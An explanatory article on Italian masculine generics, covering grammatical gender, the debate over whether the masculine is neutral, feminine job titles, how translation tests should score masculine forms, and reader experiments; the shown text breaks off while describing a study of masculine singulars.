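# Masculine generics in Italian and gender bias in language technologies

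## How Italian marks gender and when it uses the masculine

Every Italian noun has a grammatical gender, either masculine or feminine. Nouns for people usually match the person's gender, so a male schoolteacher is *il maestro* and a female one is *la maestra*. But speakers also use the masculine for groups of women and men, for a person whose gender they do not know, for some women in prestigious posts, and for non-binary people (those who do not identify simply as a man or simply as a woman), who have no established form of their own. A masculine form used in any of these ways is called a *masculine generic*.

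The convention matters to computer science because software now writes a good deal of Italian. Machine translation software translates text from one language into another. A language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large amount of text, called its training data, which allows it to write, answer questions and translate. A system trained on Italian text picks up the masculine generic along with the rest of the grammar, and may write the masculine where nothing in the input calls for it.

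People often confuse the question of whether the masculine is neutral in Italian, so that readers take *i cittadini* ("the citizens") to mean everyone, with the question of whether machines overuse it. Someone could think the masculine is perfectly neutral and still object to a program that keeps referring to women as men.

### Gender and agreement

*Genere e igiene verbale* (Thornton, 2022) uses the standard definition in linguistics, under which genders are classes of nouns that we can tell apart by the behaviour of the words around them. A noun's ending does not settle its gender. For example, *lama* has the same form in *un vecchio lama* ("an old Tibetan monk") and *una vecchia lama* ("an old blade"), but the article and adjective show that it is masculine in the first phrase and feminine in the second.

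A noun's ending is still a good guide to its gender. According to Thornton, in a dictionary of about 130,000 entries, 99% of the nouns in *-o* are masculine and about 87% of those in *-a* are feminine. Nouns in *-e*, which include quite a few job titles, are far less predictable: 51% are masculine, 41% are feminine and the rest can be either.

Italian articles, adjectives and many participles take the gender of the noun or person they go with, which is called *agreement*. The most common endings are *-o* for the masculine singular and *-i* for its plural, and *-a* for the feminine singular and *-e* for its plural. Some adjectives have one form for both genders. In *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translations, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) discuss an Italian sentence in which women are called *reattive*, *sensibili* and *irragionevoli*. Only *reattive* is visibly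 feminine, because the other two adjectives would look the same if the sentence were about men.

The Italian possessive *suo* agrees in gender with the noun it modifies, whereas the choice between "his" and "her" in English depends on the owner's gender. In *la sua casa*, *sua* is feminine because *casa* ("house") is feminine, and the phrase can mean either "his house" or "her house".

Italian verbs mark gender in the past participle. With the auxiliary *essere* ("to be"), the participle agrees with the subject, so *è ritornato* means "he has come back" and *è ritornata* means "she has come back". With *avere* ("to have"), the participle does not agree with the subject but can agree with an object pronoun before the verb.

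Neither of those two sentences contains a word for "he" or "she". Italian speakers normally drop the subject pronoun because the verb already shows whether the subject is "I", "you" or someone else, so the last vowel of the participle is the only sign of gender. The same happens in the first person. A woman says *sono contenta* ("I am happy") and a man says *sono contento*, while the English sentence is the same for both. A sentence can also mark the speaker's gender twice without any noun that names the speaker. To say that after an accident "they took me to the hospital and I stayed there", a man writes *portato* and *rimasto*, and a woman writes *portata* and *rimasta*.

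### Nouns for people

Nouns for people differ in how much their form shows gender. The simplest are paired nouns, which change only the final vowel: *maestro* and *maestra*, *avvocato* and *avvocata* ("lawyer"), *chirurgo* and *chirurga* ("surgeon"). A few family words use separate roots, such as *fratello* ("brother") and *sorella* ("sister").

Other nouns form the feminine with a suffix. The Accademia della Crusca, Italy's language academy, lists several in *Risposta al quesito sulla scrittura rispettosa della parità di genere* (2023), its reply to a query from the country's highest appeal court about gender in legal writing. Masculine *-tore* normally becomes *-trice* (*direttore*, *direttrice*) and *-iere* becomes *-iera*, but *professore* is an exception, with the long-established feminine *professoressa*. Some nouns have two competing feminines, such as *avvocata* and *avvocatessa*.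 Marenghi, Cardinaletti and Suozzi note in *Inclusive Language in Italian* that *avvocatessa* can have a negative connotation.

An *epicene noun* has one form for all genders. An example is *giudice* ("judge"), where the article marks the gender, with *il giudice* for a man and *la giudice* for a woman. Without the article, the gender is unmarked unless an adjective or participle shows it. Some nouns are epicene only in the singular. *Collega* ("colleague") can refer to anyone, but the plural is either masculine *colleghi* or feminine *colleghe*, so a writer who avoids marking gender in the singular still has to choose a form in the plural.

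Fixed-gender nouns keep the same gender whoever they describe. *La persona* ("the person"), *la guida* ("the guide") and *la spia* ("the spy") are always feminine, even when the person is a man, and *il membro* ("the member") is always masculine. The words around them agree with the noun, not with the person's gender, so a male spy is *la spia*, with a feminine article. Italian readers do not conclude from this that the spy is a woman. These nouns are useful to anyone who wants to avoid showing a person's gender.

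### One sentence, word by word

Take the sentence *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati*, "All the senators have been informed".

| Italian word | English | Masculine marking? | Form for a group of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| tutti | all | yes | tutte |
| i | the | yes | le |
| senatori | senators | yes | senatrici |
| sono | have (literally "are") | no | sono |
| stati | been | yes | state |
| informati | informed | yes | informate |

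Five of the six words are masculine. In the English sentence, none of the six would change if all the senators were women. A longer subject adds more masculine words. Marenghi and colleagues give the example *tutti i nostri nuovi allievi sono stati convocati* ("all our new students have been summoned"), in which seven of the eight words are masculine. A writer who wants to avoid the masculine would therefore have to deal with the article, the quantifier and both participles as well as the word for "senators".

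In *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione*, "Every member of the Senate has received the information", no word changes form with the member's gender. *Ogni* ("every") has one form for both genders, and *membro* is a fixed-gender noun that stays masculine for a woman. The articles in *del* and *l'* agree with *Senato* and *informazione*, neither of which is a person. The participle *ricevuto* would end in *-o* whether the subject was Maria or Mario, because the auxiliary is *avere*. The first sentence used *essere*, which makes the participle agree with its subject.

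The rewritten sentence therefore still contains masculine forms, and a program that counted masculine endings would still find some. But none of these forms takes its gender from the people in question. Linguists call the person or group that a word refers to its *referent*. This topic concerns only gender marking tied to a human referent, not the gender of the words for "Senate" or "sofa".

### What English leaves open

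English marks gender mainly in pronouns such as *he* and *her* and in a limited set of nouns such as *woman* and *father*. Most of its nouns for people do not mark gender, and neither do its articles, adjectives and participles. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My friends are rich". Because no word in it marks gender, the sentence has two ordinary Italian translations, *I miei amici sono ricchi* and *Le mie amiche sono ricche*, which differ in every word except the verb.

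A sentence like this is an *ambiguous source*, meaning a sentence for translation that doesn't indicate the referent's gender. Another of their examples is "The department chair said they might hire new professors". The English doesn't specify anyone's gender, but a conventional Italian translation has to mark the chair's in the article and noun (*il direttore* or *la direttrice*) and the professors' in the adjective and noun (*nuovi professori* or *nuove professoresse*). A sentence that mentions a Commissioner and then says what "he" will do is not ambiguous, because the pronoun indicates the Commissioner's gender.

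A human translator who meets an ambiguous source can check the rest of the document or ask. A program given only one sentence can do neither, and it can go wrong in two main ways. It may show a *masculine default*, tending to choose the masculine when the input doesn't indicate a gender. Or it may make a *stereotyped choice*, picking the gender by occupation or role, such as feminine for a nurse and masculine for an engineer. Rescigno and colleagues describe both patterns in translation systems. Either could produce a masculine engineer, but translating "I am a nurse" helps distinguish them, because the default gives *un infermiere* and the stereotype gives *un'infermiera*.

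### The masculine beyond men

Human writers of Italian used the masculine convention long before language technologies did. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests of how well language models can recognise and avoid gendered Italian, lists four kinds of referent besides men for which Italian uses the masculine. It also sorts the wording into three types, following guidelines drawn up for university administrative documents in *Beyond Obscuration and Visibility* (Rosola, Frenda and colleagues, 2023). In the examples below, M marks a masculine word.

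Italian uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so *i cittadini* (the.M citizens.M) can refer to citizens of all genders. This use is called the *overextended masculine*, and one man in a group of women is enough to call for it. It is common in everyday Italian. The Accademia della Crusca cites *Siete arrivati tutti?* ("Have you all arrived?") and points out that the Italian Constitution gives rights to *cittadini* without adding the feminine *cittadine*.

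The **generic-person masculine** refers to an unknown or generic person. In *Il candidato deve avere tutti i requisiti* (the.M candidate.M must have all the requirements), the candidate is whoever applies. Frenda and colleagues call this the "generic masculine", a phrase that other writers use for all of these cases. Job descriptions and laws also use it to name an office regardless of who holds it, as when the Constitution refers to *il Presidente del Consiglio*, the prime minister. It is not always clearly distinct from the overextended masculine. Annotators who labelled university documents for the tests put some phrases, such as *alcuni docenti* ("some teachers"), under both headings.

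**Women in prestigious posts.** In *il professore ordinario Maria Rossi* (the.M professor.M full.M Maria Rossi), three masculine words precede a woman's name. This is the *incongruous masculine*, and it differs from the other two because the writer knows who the referent is. Cettolin, in *Ma se parlo al maschile, le vedi le donne?*, lists *avvocato*, *ministro* ("minister") and *assessore* (a member of a local or regional executive) as titles that Italians commonly use for women, though all three have regular feminines. Some honours have been slower to change, and *cavaliere del lavoro*, a state title for achievement in business, has so far stayed masculine even for women. Using *il membro* for a woman is different because the noun is always masculine, so the writer has made no choice.

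**Non-binary people.** To say that Alex, who is non-binary, has arrived, a speaker of standard Italian can use the masculine *Alex è arrivato* (Alex is arrived.M) or the feminine *Alex è arrivata* (Alex is arrived.F). There is no codified third form, and in practice speakers often use the masculine. The three labels fit this case poorly because an incongruous gender is one that does not match the referent's, and neither form matches Alex's. Grossi (2026), in *Making An Italian Non Binary Language*, lists feasibility and exhaustion among the factors that shape non-binary speakers' choices.

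One cannot tell from the word alone which of these labels applies, and has to know or guess whom the writer meant. *I senatori*, for example, is a plain masculine if the senators are all men and an overextended masculine if some are women.

### One form, two readings

Marenghi and colleagues give the example *I medici dovranno prendere parte a un corso di aggiornamento* ("The doctors will have to attend a refresher course"). A reader could take *i medici* to mean only the male doctors or all the doctors. Linguists call the first reading *specific*, or exclusive, and the second *generic*, or inclusive.

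The ambiguity arises because Italian has only two sets of gender endings, while a speaker may want to refer to women, to men, or to people of any gender. The feminine normally refers only to women, and the masculine is used for both of the other meanings. Those who defend the generic use call this masculine "unmarked" (*non marcato*), meaning that the form by itself does not specify men. Both readings of the masculine include men, but only the generic reading includes anyone else.

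Context often shows whether a masculine plural refers only to men or to a mixed group. In *i professori e le professoresse*, the word *professori* can only mean the men, since the women have their own noun. On a parking notice, *i professori* alone almost certainly means everyone who teaches there. In many other sentences, the context does not settle which meaning is intended. The singular works a little differently because it picks out one person, while a plural can cover a mixed group. If a treatment chosen by *il medico* cured a patient, that doctor had a gender, but the writer may simply not have been concerned with it.

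Expectations about a job, as well as grammar, can lead readers to picture men. "The surgeons passed their exams" has no gender marking in English, but many people will still picture men because they expect surgeons to be men. In Italian, this expectation and the masculine ending can both suggest men, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes.

### Three ways around the masculine

Writers can avoid the masculine generic in three ways. *Neutral wording* uses existing Italian words to refer to people without showing their gender, as in *il corpo docente* ("the teaching body") for *i professori*. *Paired forms* name both genders, as in *delle studentesse e degli studenti* ("of the female students and the male students"). *«Per il benessere di chi lavora»* (Bachis and Mondani, 2026) quotes this phrase from an Italian university's statute. *New endings* replace the gendered vowel with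 an invented gender-neutral sign, most often an asterisk or the schwa (ə). With the schwa, *il professore* becomes *lə professorə*.

Researchers call neutral wording "conservative obscuration", new endings "innovative obscuration" or "neomorphemes", and paired forms a "visibility" strategy.

There is usually more than one correct way to make a phrase gender-neutral. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of gender-neutral translation, professional rewordings of *i pensionati* ("the pensioners") include *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"), *le persone in pensione* ("people in retirement") and *chi percepisce una pensione* ("those who receive a pension"). The first two use the fixed-gender noun *persona*. The third uses *chi* ("whoever"), which takes a singular verb, so the rest of the sentence must change to match.

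Piergentili and colleagues compare neutral wording with new endings, using a sentence that means "I like to be surrounded by my friends". The ordinary version, *Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici*, uses the masculine for both the speaker (*circondato*) and the friends (*miei amici*). The version with new endings keeps all seven words in the same order and changes only the endings. The neutral version, *Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me* ("I like to have people who are friends around me"), drops the participle and is a little less natural in both Italian and English.

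## The dispute over whether the Italian masculine is neutral

Whether rewording *i professori* is worth the effort depends partly on what the masculine means when it refers to everyone. Some linguists hold that it is the "unmarked" gender, which leaves people's sex open. Their critics hold that it hides women and, in more recent versions of the argument, non-binary people. Italians also argue about what to call a particular woman who is a minister, mayor or lawyer, but that is a separate dispute, because many people who defend *i cittadini* for everyone also firmly support *la ministra*.

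### The masculine as the unmarked gender

When two elements of a language differ in one feature, linguists call the one that has the feature *marked* and the other *unmarked*. For example, *b* and *p* differ only in that the vocal cords vibrate for *b*, so *b* is marked for voicing and *p* is unmarked. *La ministro è incinta* (Cignarella, Lai and colleagues, 2021) uses voicing to explain the general sense of *marked*.

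The unmarked word in a pair often has a second, broader use. Italian *giorno* ("day") contrasts with *notte* ("night"), but three *giorni* in Rome include the nights too. *Notte* has no such use. On the view that the masculine is unmarked, it works like *giorno*, so *cittadine* specifies women, while *cittadini* specifies men only when the context sets up a contrast.

Lo Duca, in *Riflessioni su genere grammaticale e lingua inclusiva*, sets out the grammatical facts behind this view, some of which do not involve people. If *il muro* (a masculine word for "wall") and *la parete* (a feminine one) are destroyed in an earthquake and later rebuilt, Italian speakers say *sono stati ricostruiti* ("they have been rebuilt"), with masculine participles. Walls have no sex, so the masculine here is simply the form Italian uses when a sentence combines masculine and feminine nouns. The same rule gives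 *Gianni e Maria sono arrivati* ("Gianni and Maria have arrived").

Pronouns follow a similar pattern. *Chi è arrivato?* ("Who has arrived?") has a masculine participle even when the speaker doesn't know who has arrived. Lo Duca remarks that campaigners have disputed nouns but neglected pronouns. She also points out that the polite pronoun *lei* is feminine but is used for men too. A student who apologises to a male professor with *scusi se la disturbo* ("sorry to disturb you") uses a feminine pronoun without suggesting that he is a woman.

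The Accademia della Crusca took the view that the masculine is unmarked in its reply to the appeal court, published on 9 March 2023. It called the masculine plural the best means Italian has for people of all genders to feel represented, as long as speakers understand it as inclusive. The academy argued that the alternatives can be absurd in everyday speech, since somebody shouting *Scendete tutti da quella barca* ("Everyone get off that boat") because the boat is sinking will not stop to add the feminine *tutte*.

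For legal writing, the academy recommended neutral wording first, such as *il personale* ("the staff") instead of *i dipendenti* ("the employees"), and accepted the masculine plural only where neutral wording is impossible. It expressly excluded the masculine singular, except when the word names an office in the abstract.

Claudio Marazzini, then president of the Accademia della Crusca, prefers the term "unmarked masculine" to "overextended masculine" because he finds it less heated and more scientific. In *L'Accademia della Crusca e il linguaggio di genere* (Marazzini, 2023), he describes a ceremony at the University of Florence on 21 February 2022, where a student representative used feminine forms to refer to everyone. The audience thought she meant only women until she explained. She later slipped back into the masculine, for example with *laureati* ("graduates"). Marazzini sees this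 as proof that even people who oppose the system cannot avoid using it.

The episode suggests that Italians do not hear the feminine as generic unless they are told beforehand. It is weaker evidence about the masculine, because nobody asked that audience whom they pictured when other speakers said *gli studenti*.

The whole argument from markedness has the same gap. The example of the two walls makes it hard to deny that the masculine is the default in Italian agreement, but it does not follow that a reader of *i medici* ("the doctors") thinks of women as readily as men. Readers know from common sense that three *giorni* ("days") in Rome include the nights, but the context often leaves open whether *i medici* includes women, and the grammar allows that reading without requiring it.

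The academy's reply cites work by the neurolinguist Andrea Moro to argue against the idea that language filters our perception of reality. But a reader can take *i medici* to mean men without Italian having shaped her view of the world, because she may simply have picked one of two available meanings. Experiments can measure how often readers do this, and Thornton, whom Bachis and Mondani quote, believes that a considerable number of them already show a male reading.

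Cignarella and colleagues mention that "unmarked" can also be used more loosely, for whatever is usual and goes unnoticed. A critic can agree that the masculine is unmarked in this sense and object to it for that reason.

### Alma Sabatini's recommendations

The Italian debate began with Alma Sabatini, an English teacher and feminist campaigner who sat on the national commission for equality between women and men. In 1986 she published *Raccomandazioni per un uso non sessista della lingua italiana* ("Recommendations for a non-sexist use of the Italian language") for schools and schoolbook publishers. A longer book, *Il sessismo nella lingua italiana* ("Sexism in the Italian language"), followed in 1987. Sabatini held that a language reflects the society that speaks it and limits what its speakers can think and imagine.

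Sabatini objected to, among other uses, *uomo* ("man") for humanity. In its summary of her work, the Università di Pisa (2025) gives the example *la comparsa dell'uomo sulla Terra* ("the appearance of man on Earth"). Lo Duca lists the replacements that Sabatini and later official guides proposed, including *diritti umani* ("human rights") for *diritti dell'uomo* ("rights of man") and *le bambine e i bambini* ("the girls and the boys") for *i bambini* ("the children"). For mixed groups, Sabatini also suggested using the gender of the majority, so nine women and one man would take the feminine.

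Sabatini advised forming feminine job titles by the ordinary rules of Italian. She discouraged the suffix *-essa*, so she preferred *avvocata* to *avvocatessa*. Lo Duca explains that writers had long used new words in *-essa* to mock women entering the professions. The suffix also has no masculine counterpart, since it is added to a masculine word, whereas *-trice* replaces the masculine *-tore*. Sabatini also wanted writers to drop the article before women's surnames, because newspapers wrote *la Iotti* for the politician Nilde Iotti but plain *Pertini* for the president Sandro Pertini.

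Raffaella Setti of the Crusca's language advice service writes in *I contesti dell'italiano* (Cilloni, Durkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) that the press reacted to Sabatini's advice with polemic and some mockery. Lo Duca admits she had hardly noticed the problem before Sabatini raised it. Official bodies gradually took up much of the advice, starting with a government style code for public offices in 1993. Practice has been less consistent. Marazzini observes that nearly all public speakers who try to follow a shared norm now say *studenti e studentesse*, but Bachis and Mondani (2026) found that only five of the 61 public universities apply non-discriminatory wording in their statutes.

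Sabatini's claim that language limits thought is ambitious and hard to test, but most of her advice does not depend on it. If readers of *i bambini* are even somewhat less likely to think of girls, that is a reason to write *le bambine e i bambini*. Her advice on titles does not depend on any psychological claim, because *ministra* is the feminine of *ministro* just as *maestra* is the feminine of *maestro*.

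Some linguists who want change also accept that the grammar itself is not sexist. Bachis and Mondani quote Cecilia Robustelli, who has written several official guides, as saying that sexism lies in how people use Italian, not in the language itself. In *Genere o generi?*, Fusco says that stereotypes exist more in people's minds than in the structure of the language, which implies that new wording would not remove them.

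A separate objection is that avoiding the masculine is cumbersome. Lo Duca rewrites a short message to students about late essays, using paired feminine and masculine forms throughout. The result includes *delle ritardatarie e dei ritardatari* ("some latecomers"), then *queste ultime e questi ultimi* ("the latter"), then *ammesse e ammessi* ("admitted"). She says she would never write such a passage. She also finds many masculine generics in a book by Vera Gheno, a linguist who favours inclusive language, although the publisher had revised the text to remove them.

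These examples show that full consistency is burdensome, but a writer can avoid the masculine in a job advertisement and keep it in a history of the ancient Romans. If readers tend to picture men when they read the masculine, that is a reason to avoid it, but the writer must still weigh it against length, clarity and the purpose of the text.

### The argument that the convention is an injustice

Martina Rosola, the philosopher of language who led the work on guidelines for university documents, has made a moral argument against the convention in *Linguistic Hermeneutical Injustice*. The title adapts a term of the philosopher Miranda Fricker. *Hermeneutical injustice* is the harm that people suffer when a society's shared means of understanding leave their experience without adequate expression, because they have had too little part in shaping those means. The argument draws on the description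 of Italian in Rosola's abstract, which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, carries. With Fricker's concept filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Italian marks gender on every noun and on the words that agree with it, so a speaker can seldom mention a person without choosing a gender.
2. The norm for nouns for people is that the grammatical gender matches the referent's gender.
3. Rosola identifies four circumstances in which the two come apart, among them reference to non-binary people, to women and non-binary people in traditionally male professions, and to generic referents.
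4. The people concerned therefore lack an accepted way of speaking about themselves, or of hearing others speak about them, that fits who they are.
5. They lack it because they have had less say than men over which forms count as normal Italian, and this makes the lack unjust and not merely inconvenient.

A defender of the unmarked masculine would deny that *i cittadini* ("the citizens") fails to match anyone it refers to, because on that view the form leaves sex open. For generic referents, the injustice argument therefore depends on whether the masculine is unmarked and cannot settle that question.

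Italian has the word *ministra*, so a woman in a male profession such as this is left out only when other people are unwilling to use the feminine form. The argument is strongest for non-binary people, because standard Italian has no form for them. The paired forms that Sabatini favoured do not help non-binary people, and may make the omission more obvious by naming two genders.

In *The Case for a Duty to Use Gender-Fair Language in Democratic Representation*, Fumagalli and Rosola (2024) defend an "imperfect" duty, one that leaves people some freedom over when and how to fulfil it. They argue that ministers and presidents have a further reason to observe it. If they choose unfair wording, they cast doubt on their commitment to respect all citizens, present and future, as possible participants in making the law. Because this argument concerns what the wording conveys about the official, it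 would keep some force even if most readers understood the masculine inclusively, so long as the public knew that an alternative existed and that the official had refused it.

### Declaring a gender inclusive

In May 2024 the University of Trento approved general regulations written in the feminine. Article 1 provides that the feminine terms refer to all persons, and later articles use *la Presidente* and *la Rettrice* ("the rector") regardless of who holds the post. The rector explained that paired forms would have made the document heavy, so the administrative staff drafted it in a single gender. They chose the feminine partly to keep the issue in front of the university's governing bodies.

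Bachis and Mondani report that the Università Politecnica delle Marche, by contrast, states at the foot of every page of its website that it uses the overextended masculine only to keep the text simple and that readers should consider it inclusive.

Both universities defined the official meaning of their words, as a contract can, but they could not control what readers would think of partway through the text. Trento's feminine would mislead readers without the explanation, while most Italian institutions use the masculine for everyone and explain nothing. A defender of the unmarked view can cite this difference as evidence of how Italian works. A critic can answer that the Marche university evidently no longer expected every reader to assume the inclusive meaning.

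### Titles for women

The public has asked more about job titles than about generics or new endings. Setti searched the Crusca's archive of questions from 2002 to March 2024 and found 424 about feminines and professions, 60 about the asterisk and 27 about the schwa. One of the earliest, from October 2002, asked whether *la sindaca* ("the mayor") and *la ministro* in the newspapers were a sign of linguistic evolution or just ignorance.

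People who write *il ministro Maria Rossi* usually argue that *ministro* names an office regardless of the holder's sex. Lo Duca replies that nobody objects to *operaia* ("factory worker") or *cuoca* ("cook"), and suspects that the real difference is prestige. She adds that after *il ministro Maria Rossi*, a writer has to choose between *è stato convocato* and *è stata convocata* ("has been summoned"), and then between *gli* ("to him") and *le* ("to her"), a problem that *la ministra* avoids.

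The Accademia della Crusca agrees. In the same reply in which it defended the masculine plural, it urged legal writers to use feminine titles widely and without hesitation, including *la giudice istruttrice* ("the investigating judge") and *Pubblica Ministera* ("public prosecutor"). So the unmarked view, at least as the academy holds it, does not support the incongruous masculine. A form that leaves sex open is useful when the writer doesn't know who is meant or means everyone, but not when the title refers to a specific woman such as Maria Rossi.

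A harder objection is that some women want masculine titles. The conductor Beatrice Venezi asked to be called *direttore d'orchestra* at the Sanremo song festival in 2021. In 2022, after Giorgia Meloni became prime minister, the secretary general of her office instructed the ministries to call her *Il Signor Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri* (*Signor* means "Mr"). Some days later, after protests, her office changed this to *il Presidente del Consiglio*. *Presidente* has the same form for men and women, so without *Signor*, only the masculine article *il* was still in dispute.

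Not all journalists complied. Lo Duca cites a survey of news from early 2024 in which *la presidente* was more common, but Setti's web search in September 2024 returned 90,600 results for *il presidente Meloni* and 49,000 for *la presidente Meloni*. Both findings may be right, because a web search also counts official pages and copies.

Sabatini had answered the objection by 1987, writing that women who choose the masculine confirm that it holds the true prestige and power and that a woman must adapt to it if she wants to rise. Robustelli adds that women's emancipation at work and in politics first aimed at parity with men.

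A woman who finds *direttore* more authoritative than *direttrice* is not treating the masculine as neutral, since a neutral form would carry no extra authority. But another woman may want the title that all her predecessors had because, to her, it names the post. Explaining where a woman's preference comes from also does not justify ignoring it. Lo Duca notes that some European guidance tells writers to follow the wishes of the woman concerned.

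Preferences also change. Maria Elena Boschi said on television in March 2014 that she liked *ministro*, but by July 2017 she had settled on *ministra*. In the Padua bar association's guidelines (Ordine degli Avvocati di Padova, *Linee Guida*, 2025), one office-holder recalls signing interchangeably as *Il Presidente* or *La Presidente* and nearly always using the masculine in official acts. She later came to think that such apparently trivial forms are often the first step towards real change.

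Party politics has hardened the positions. In March 2016, after Laura Boldrini, the speaker of the lower house, had asked to be called *la presidente*, the newspaper *Il Giornale* falsely claimed in a headline that the Crusca had approved *presidenta*. In July 2024, the press reported that a member of the right-wing Lega was preparing a bill to ban feminine titles from official documents, with fines of up to €5,000. Colleagues from the same political camp quickly stopped it. *Il Sussidiario* reported that the Crusca's president, Paolo D'Achille, urged caution about legislating on language because laws strongly affect society and must be clear.

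### What counts as an error in a translation

Researchers who test translation software have to take a side in this dispute when they decide how to score masculine forms. The table compares the Accademia della Crusca's version of the view that the masculine is unmarked with the view that it hides people who are not men.

| English source | Masculine translation | On the Crusca's view | On the critics' view |
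|---|---|---|---|
| The senators have been informed | *I senatori sono stati informati* | Acceptable | Biased; neutral wording or paired forms would be better |
| The candidate must sign | *Il candidato deve firmare* | Doubtful, since the academy defends the plural and not, in general, the singular | Biased |
| Minister Maria Rossi has arrived | *Il ministro Maria Rossi è arrivato* | Error | Error |

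Both sides agree that a named woman should be referred to in the feminine, apart from those who treat *ministro* as the fixed name of an office. They disagree most about plurals. If a test combines both kinds of sentence into one score, different readers will therefore interpret that score differently.

The theories also differ on how to score a feminine translation. If the masculine is unmarked, *le senatrici* mistranslates "the senators" because it adds that they are all women, while *i senatori* adds nothing. A program that chose between the two at random would then be wrong half the time. If readers instead take both forms as statements about gender, both add information that the English lacks, and choosing at random at least spreads the mistakes evenly.

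Stereotyped choices, such as using a masculine form for an engineer and a feminine form for a nurse, are easier to judge. The belief that the masculine is neutral cannot justify them, because a neutral masculine would also work for the nurse.

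## Experiments on how Italian readers understand masculine nouns

Experiments can test whether readers take a masculine plural such as *i medici* ("the doctors") to mean only men or people of any gender. Researchers might show participants a sentence and record whether the participants accept that some of the doctors are women, or ask them to pick a matching photograph. Psychologists have run many such experiments in French, German and Spanish, but far fewer in Italian. The experiments in those first three languages have mostly found that readers of a masculine noun tend to think of men.

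A masculine plural such as *i medici* can refer to women and men together, but a singular such as *il medico* cannot when it refers to one particular person. Findings about the plural therefore do not apply to that use of the singular. Findings about either also provide little evidence of how readers understand the masculine in a job notice, where the noun does not yet refer to a particular person.

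### Masculine plurals for groups

In *Exploring the applicability and effectiveness of gender-sensitive language*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Naples, Safina repeated in Italian an experiment that Julia Tibblin and colleagues had run in French. Participants read a sentence such as *I camerieri della trattoria attraversavano la strada* ("The waiters from the trattoria were crossing the road"). They then pressed the space bar to replace it with a second sentence, which said that several women (or, in half of the test items, several men) had umbrellas because bad weather was forecast. They had to decide quickly whether the second sentence was a plausible continuation of the first. The instructions made clear that the women were among the waiters. A participant who had pictured only men should find the women odd, and either reject the second sentence or take longer to accept it.

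Safina recruited 130 native speakers online in April 2024 and analysed the answers of 115, whose mean age was 33. Their attitudes to gender-sensitive language were negative (37%), neutral (34%) or positive (29%). Each person judged 22 test pairs, mixed with 44 others that were mostly nonsensical, so that "no" was often the right answer. The test nouns all named roles that Italians in an earlier survey had considered about equally typical of women and men, so stereotypes about the roles were unlikely to explain any leaning towards men.

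Each participant saw only one kind of wording in the first sentence: the masculine plural, paired forms (*i camerieri e le cameriere*), neutral wording (*il personale della trattoria*, "the trattoria staff") or the schwa (*ə nuotatorə*, "the swimmers").

After the masculine plural, readers accepted 216 of the 312 continuations about women, or 69%. The 96 they rejected made up 73% of all rejections after that wording, so they rejected continuations about women nearly three times as often as those about men.

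Safina gives the full results as odds, meaning the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". For a masculine plural followed by men, the odds of a "yes" were 13.56 to 1. Changing the men to women multiplied the odds by 0.21, which gives 2.85 to 1, or a 74% chance of acceptance. The 74% differs from the raw 69% because it describes a typical reader and a typical noun. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

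| Wording of the first sentence | Chance of accepting "men" | Chance of accepting "women" | Odds for women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine plural | 93% | 74% | 0.21 |
| Paired forms | 93% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Neutral wording | 95% | 92% | 0.59 |
| Schwa | 79% | 83% | 1.31 |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant only after the masculine plural. Readers were significantly more willing to accept the women after either paired forms or neutral wording. Safina concludes that neutral wording still leaves a slight bias towards men, as it did in French, but the remaining difference in her Italian data is small enough to be due to chance.

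These results suggest that the masculine plural isn't neutral, since a neutral form should have made women as acceptable as men. They don't show that it excludes women either, because readers accepted the women about seven times in ten.

The response times are much weaker evidence. On average, readers were slowest to accept a continuation that mentioned women after a masculine plural. Paired forms produced the fastest answers overall, and neutral wording was about as slow as the masculine. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and Safina had only 2,013 answers, compared with 2,966 in the French experiment. People who accepted the women took 2.8 seconds on average, while those who rejected them took 3.0. We would expect those who accepted them to be slower if they had first pictured men and then changed their minds.

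Experiments with pictures give less clear results. In an earlier experiment, Safina asked 44 people to read short texts about groups, such as singers arriving for a concert, and choose the picture that fitted best. After a masculine plural, they chose a mixed group 65% of the time and a group of men 12% of the time, which seems to strongly support the neutral reading.

Safina herself distrusts the earlier experiment. Most of the participants were young graduates with a keen interest in gender-sensitive language, and some had taken part in her previous research on the subject. Each participant also saw several kinds of wording, which made its purpose easier to guess. Another reason for doubt is that participants chose the picture of women alone for nearly a quarter of the masculine plurals, a reading that Italian grammar does not allow. The later experiment is better evidence because it had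 more participants, a wider range of attitudes and one kind of wording per person.

Marenghi and colleagues gave 80 native speakers aged 18 to 30 a more elaborate task. Participants pretended to help a university committee by reading descriptions of candidates, rating their academic profiles and choosing matching photographs. For each plural description, they chose among six groups of three people: all men, all women, all non-binary people, or one of three mixtures. Another 90 people had already rated how feminine or masculine the faces looked.

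For the two descriptions with *i candidati* ("the candidates"), 29% and 39% of participants chose the group of men. Marenghi and colleagues describe this as the choice of the majority, but it was only the most popular single choice. More participants, 56% and 42.5%, chose one of the three mixed groups, all of which included a man. Someone choosing at random would pick the men 17% of the time and a mixed group 50% of the time, so readers chose the men about twice as often as chance would predict and mixed groups about as often. As in Safina's main experiment, readers leaned towards men but still included other people.

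The authors also see a sign of ambiguity in the long time people spent on masculine plurals, 79 seconds on average. However, people spent 77 seconds on feminine plurals, and both figures include reading the description and rating the candidates.

All these texts were short. Safina mentions French research by Pozniak and colleagues (2023) in which the effects of wording shrank or disappeared in longer, more realistic texts, such as brochures for university activities. A masculine plural in a long Italian document may therefore affect readers less than one in an isolated sentence.

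### Masculine singulars for one person

Readers' tendency to interpret masculine nouns as referring to men is much stronger in the singular. In *Districare gli stereotipi dal genere semantico in italiano*, Ducoli, Giusti and Lebani (2024) adapted another French experiment to find out how much of this tendency comes from grammar and how much from stereotypes about jobs.

The researchers used 36 epicene nouns. In an earlier survey, people had scored each role from 0 (all men) to 1 (all women). Twelve of the nouns had a male stereotype, such as *camionista* ("lorry driver", 0.15), twelve were roughly balanced, such as *giornalista* ("journalist", 0.48), and twelve had a female stereotype, such as *badante* ("carer", 0.88).

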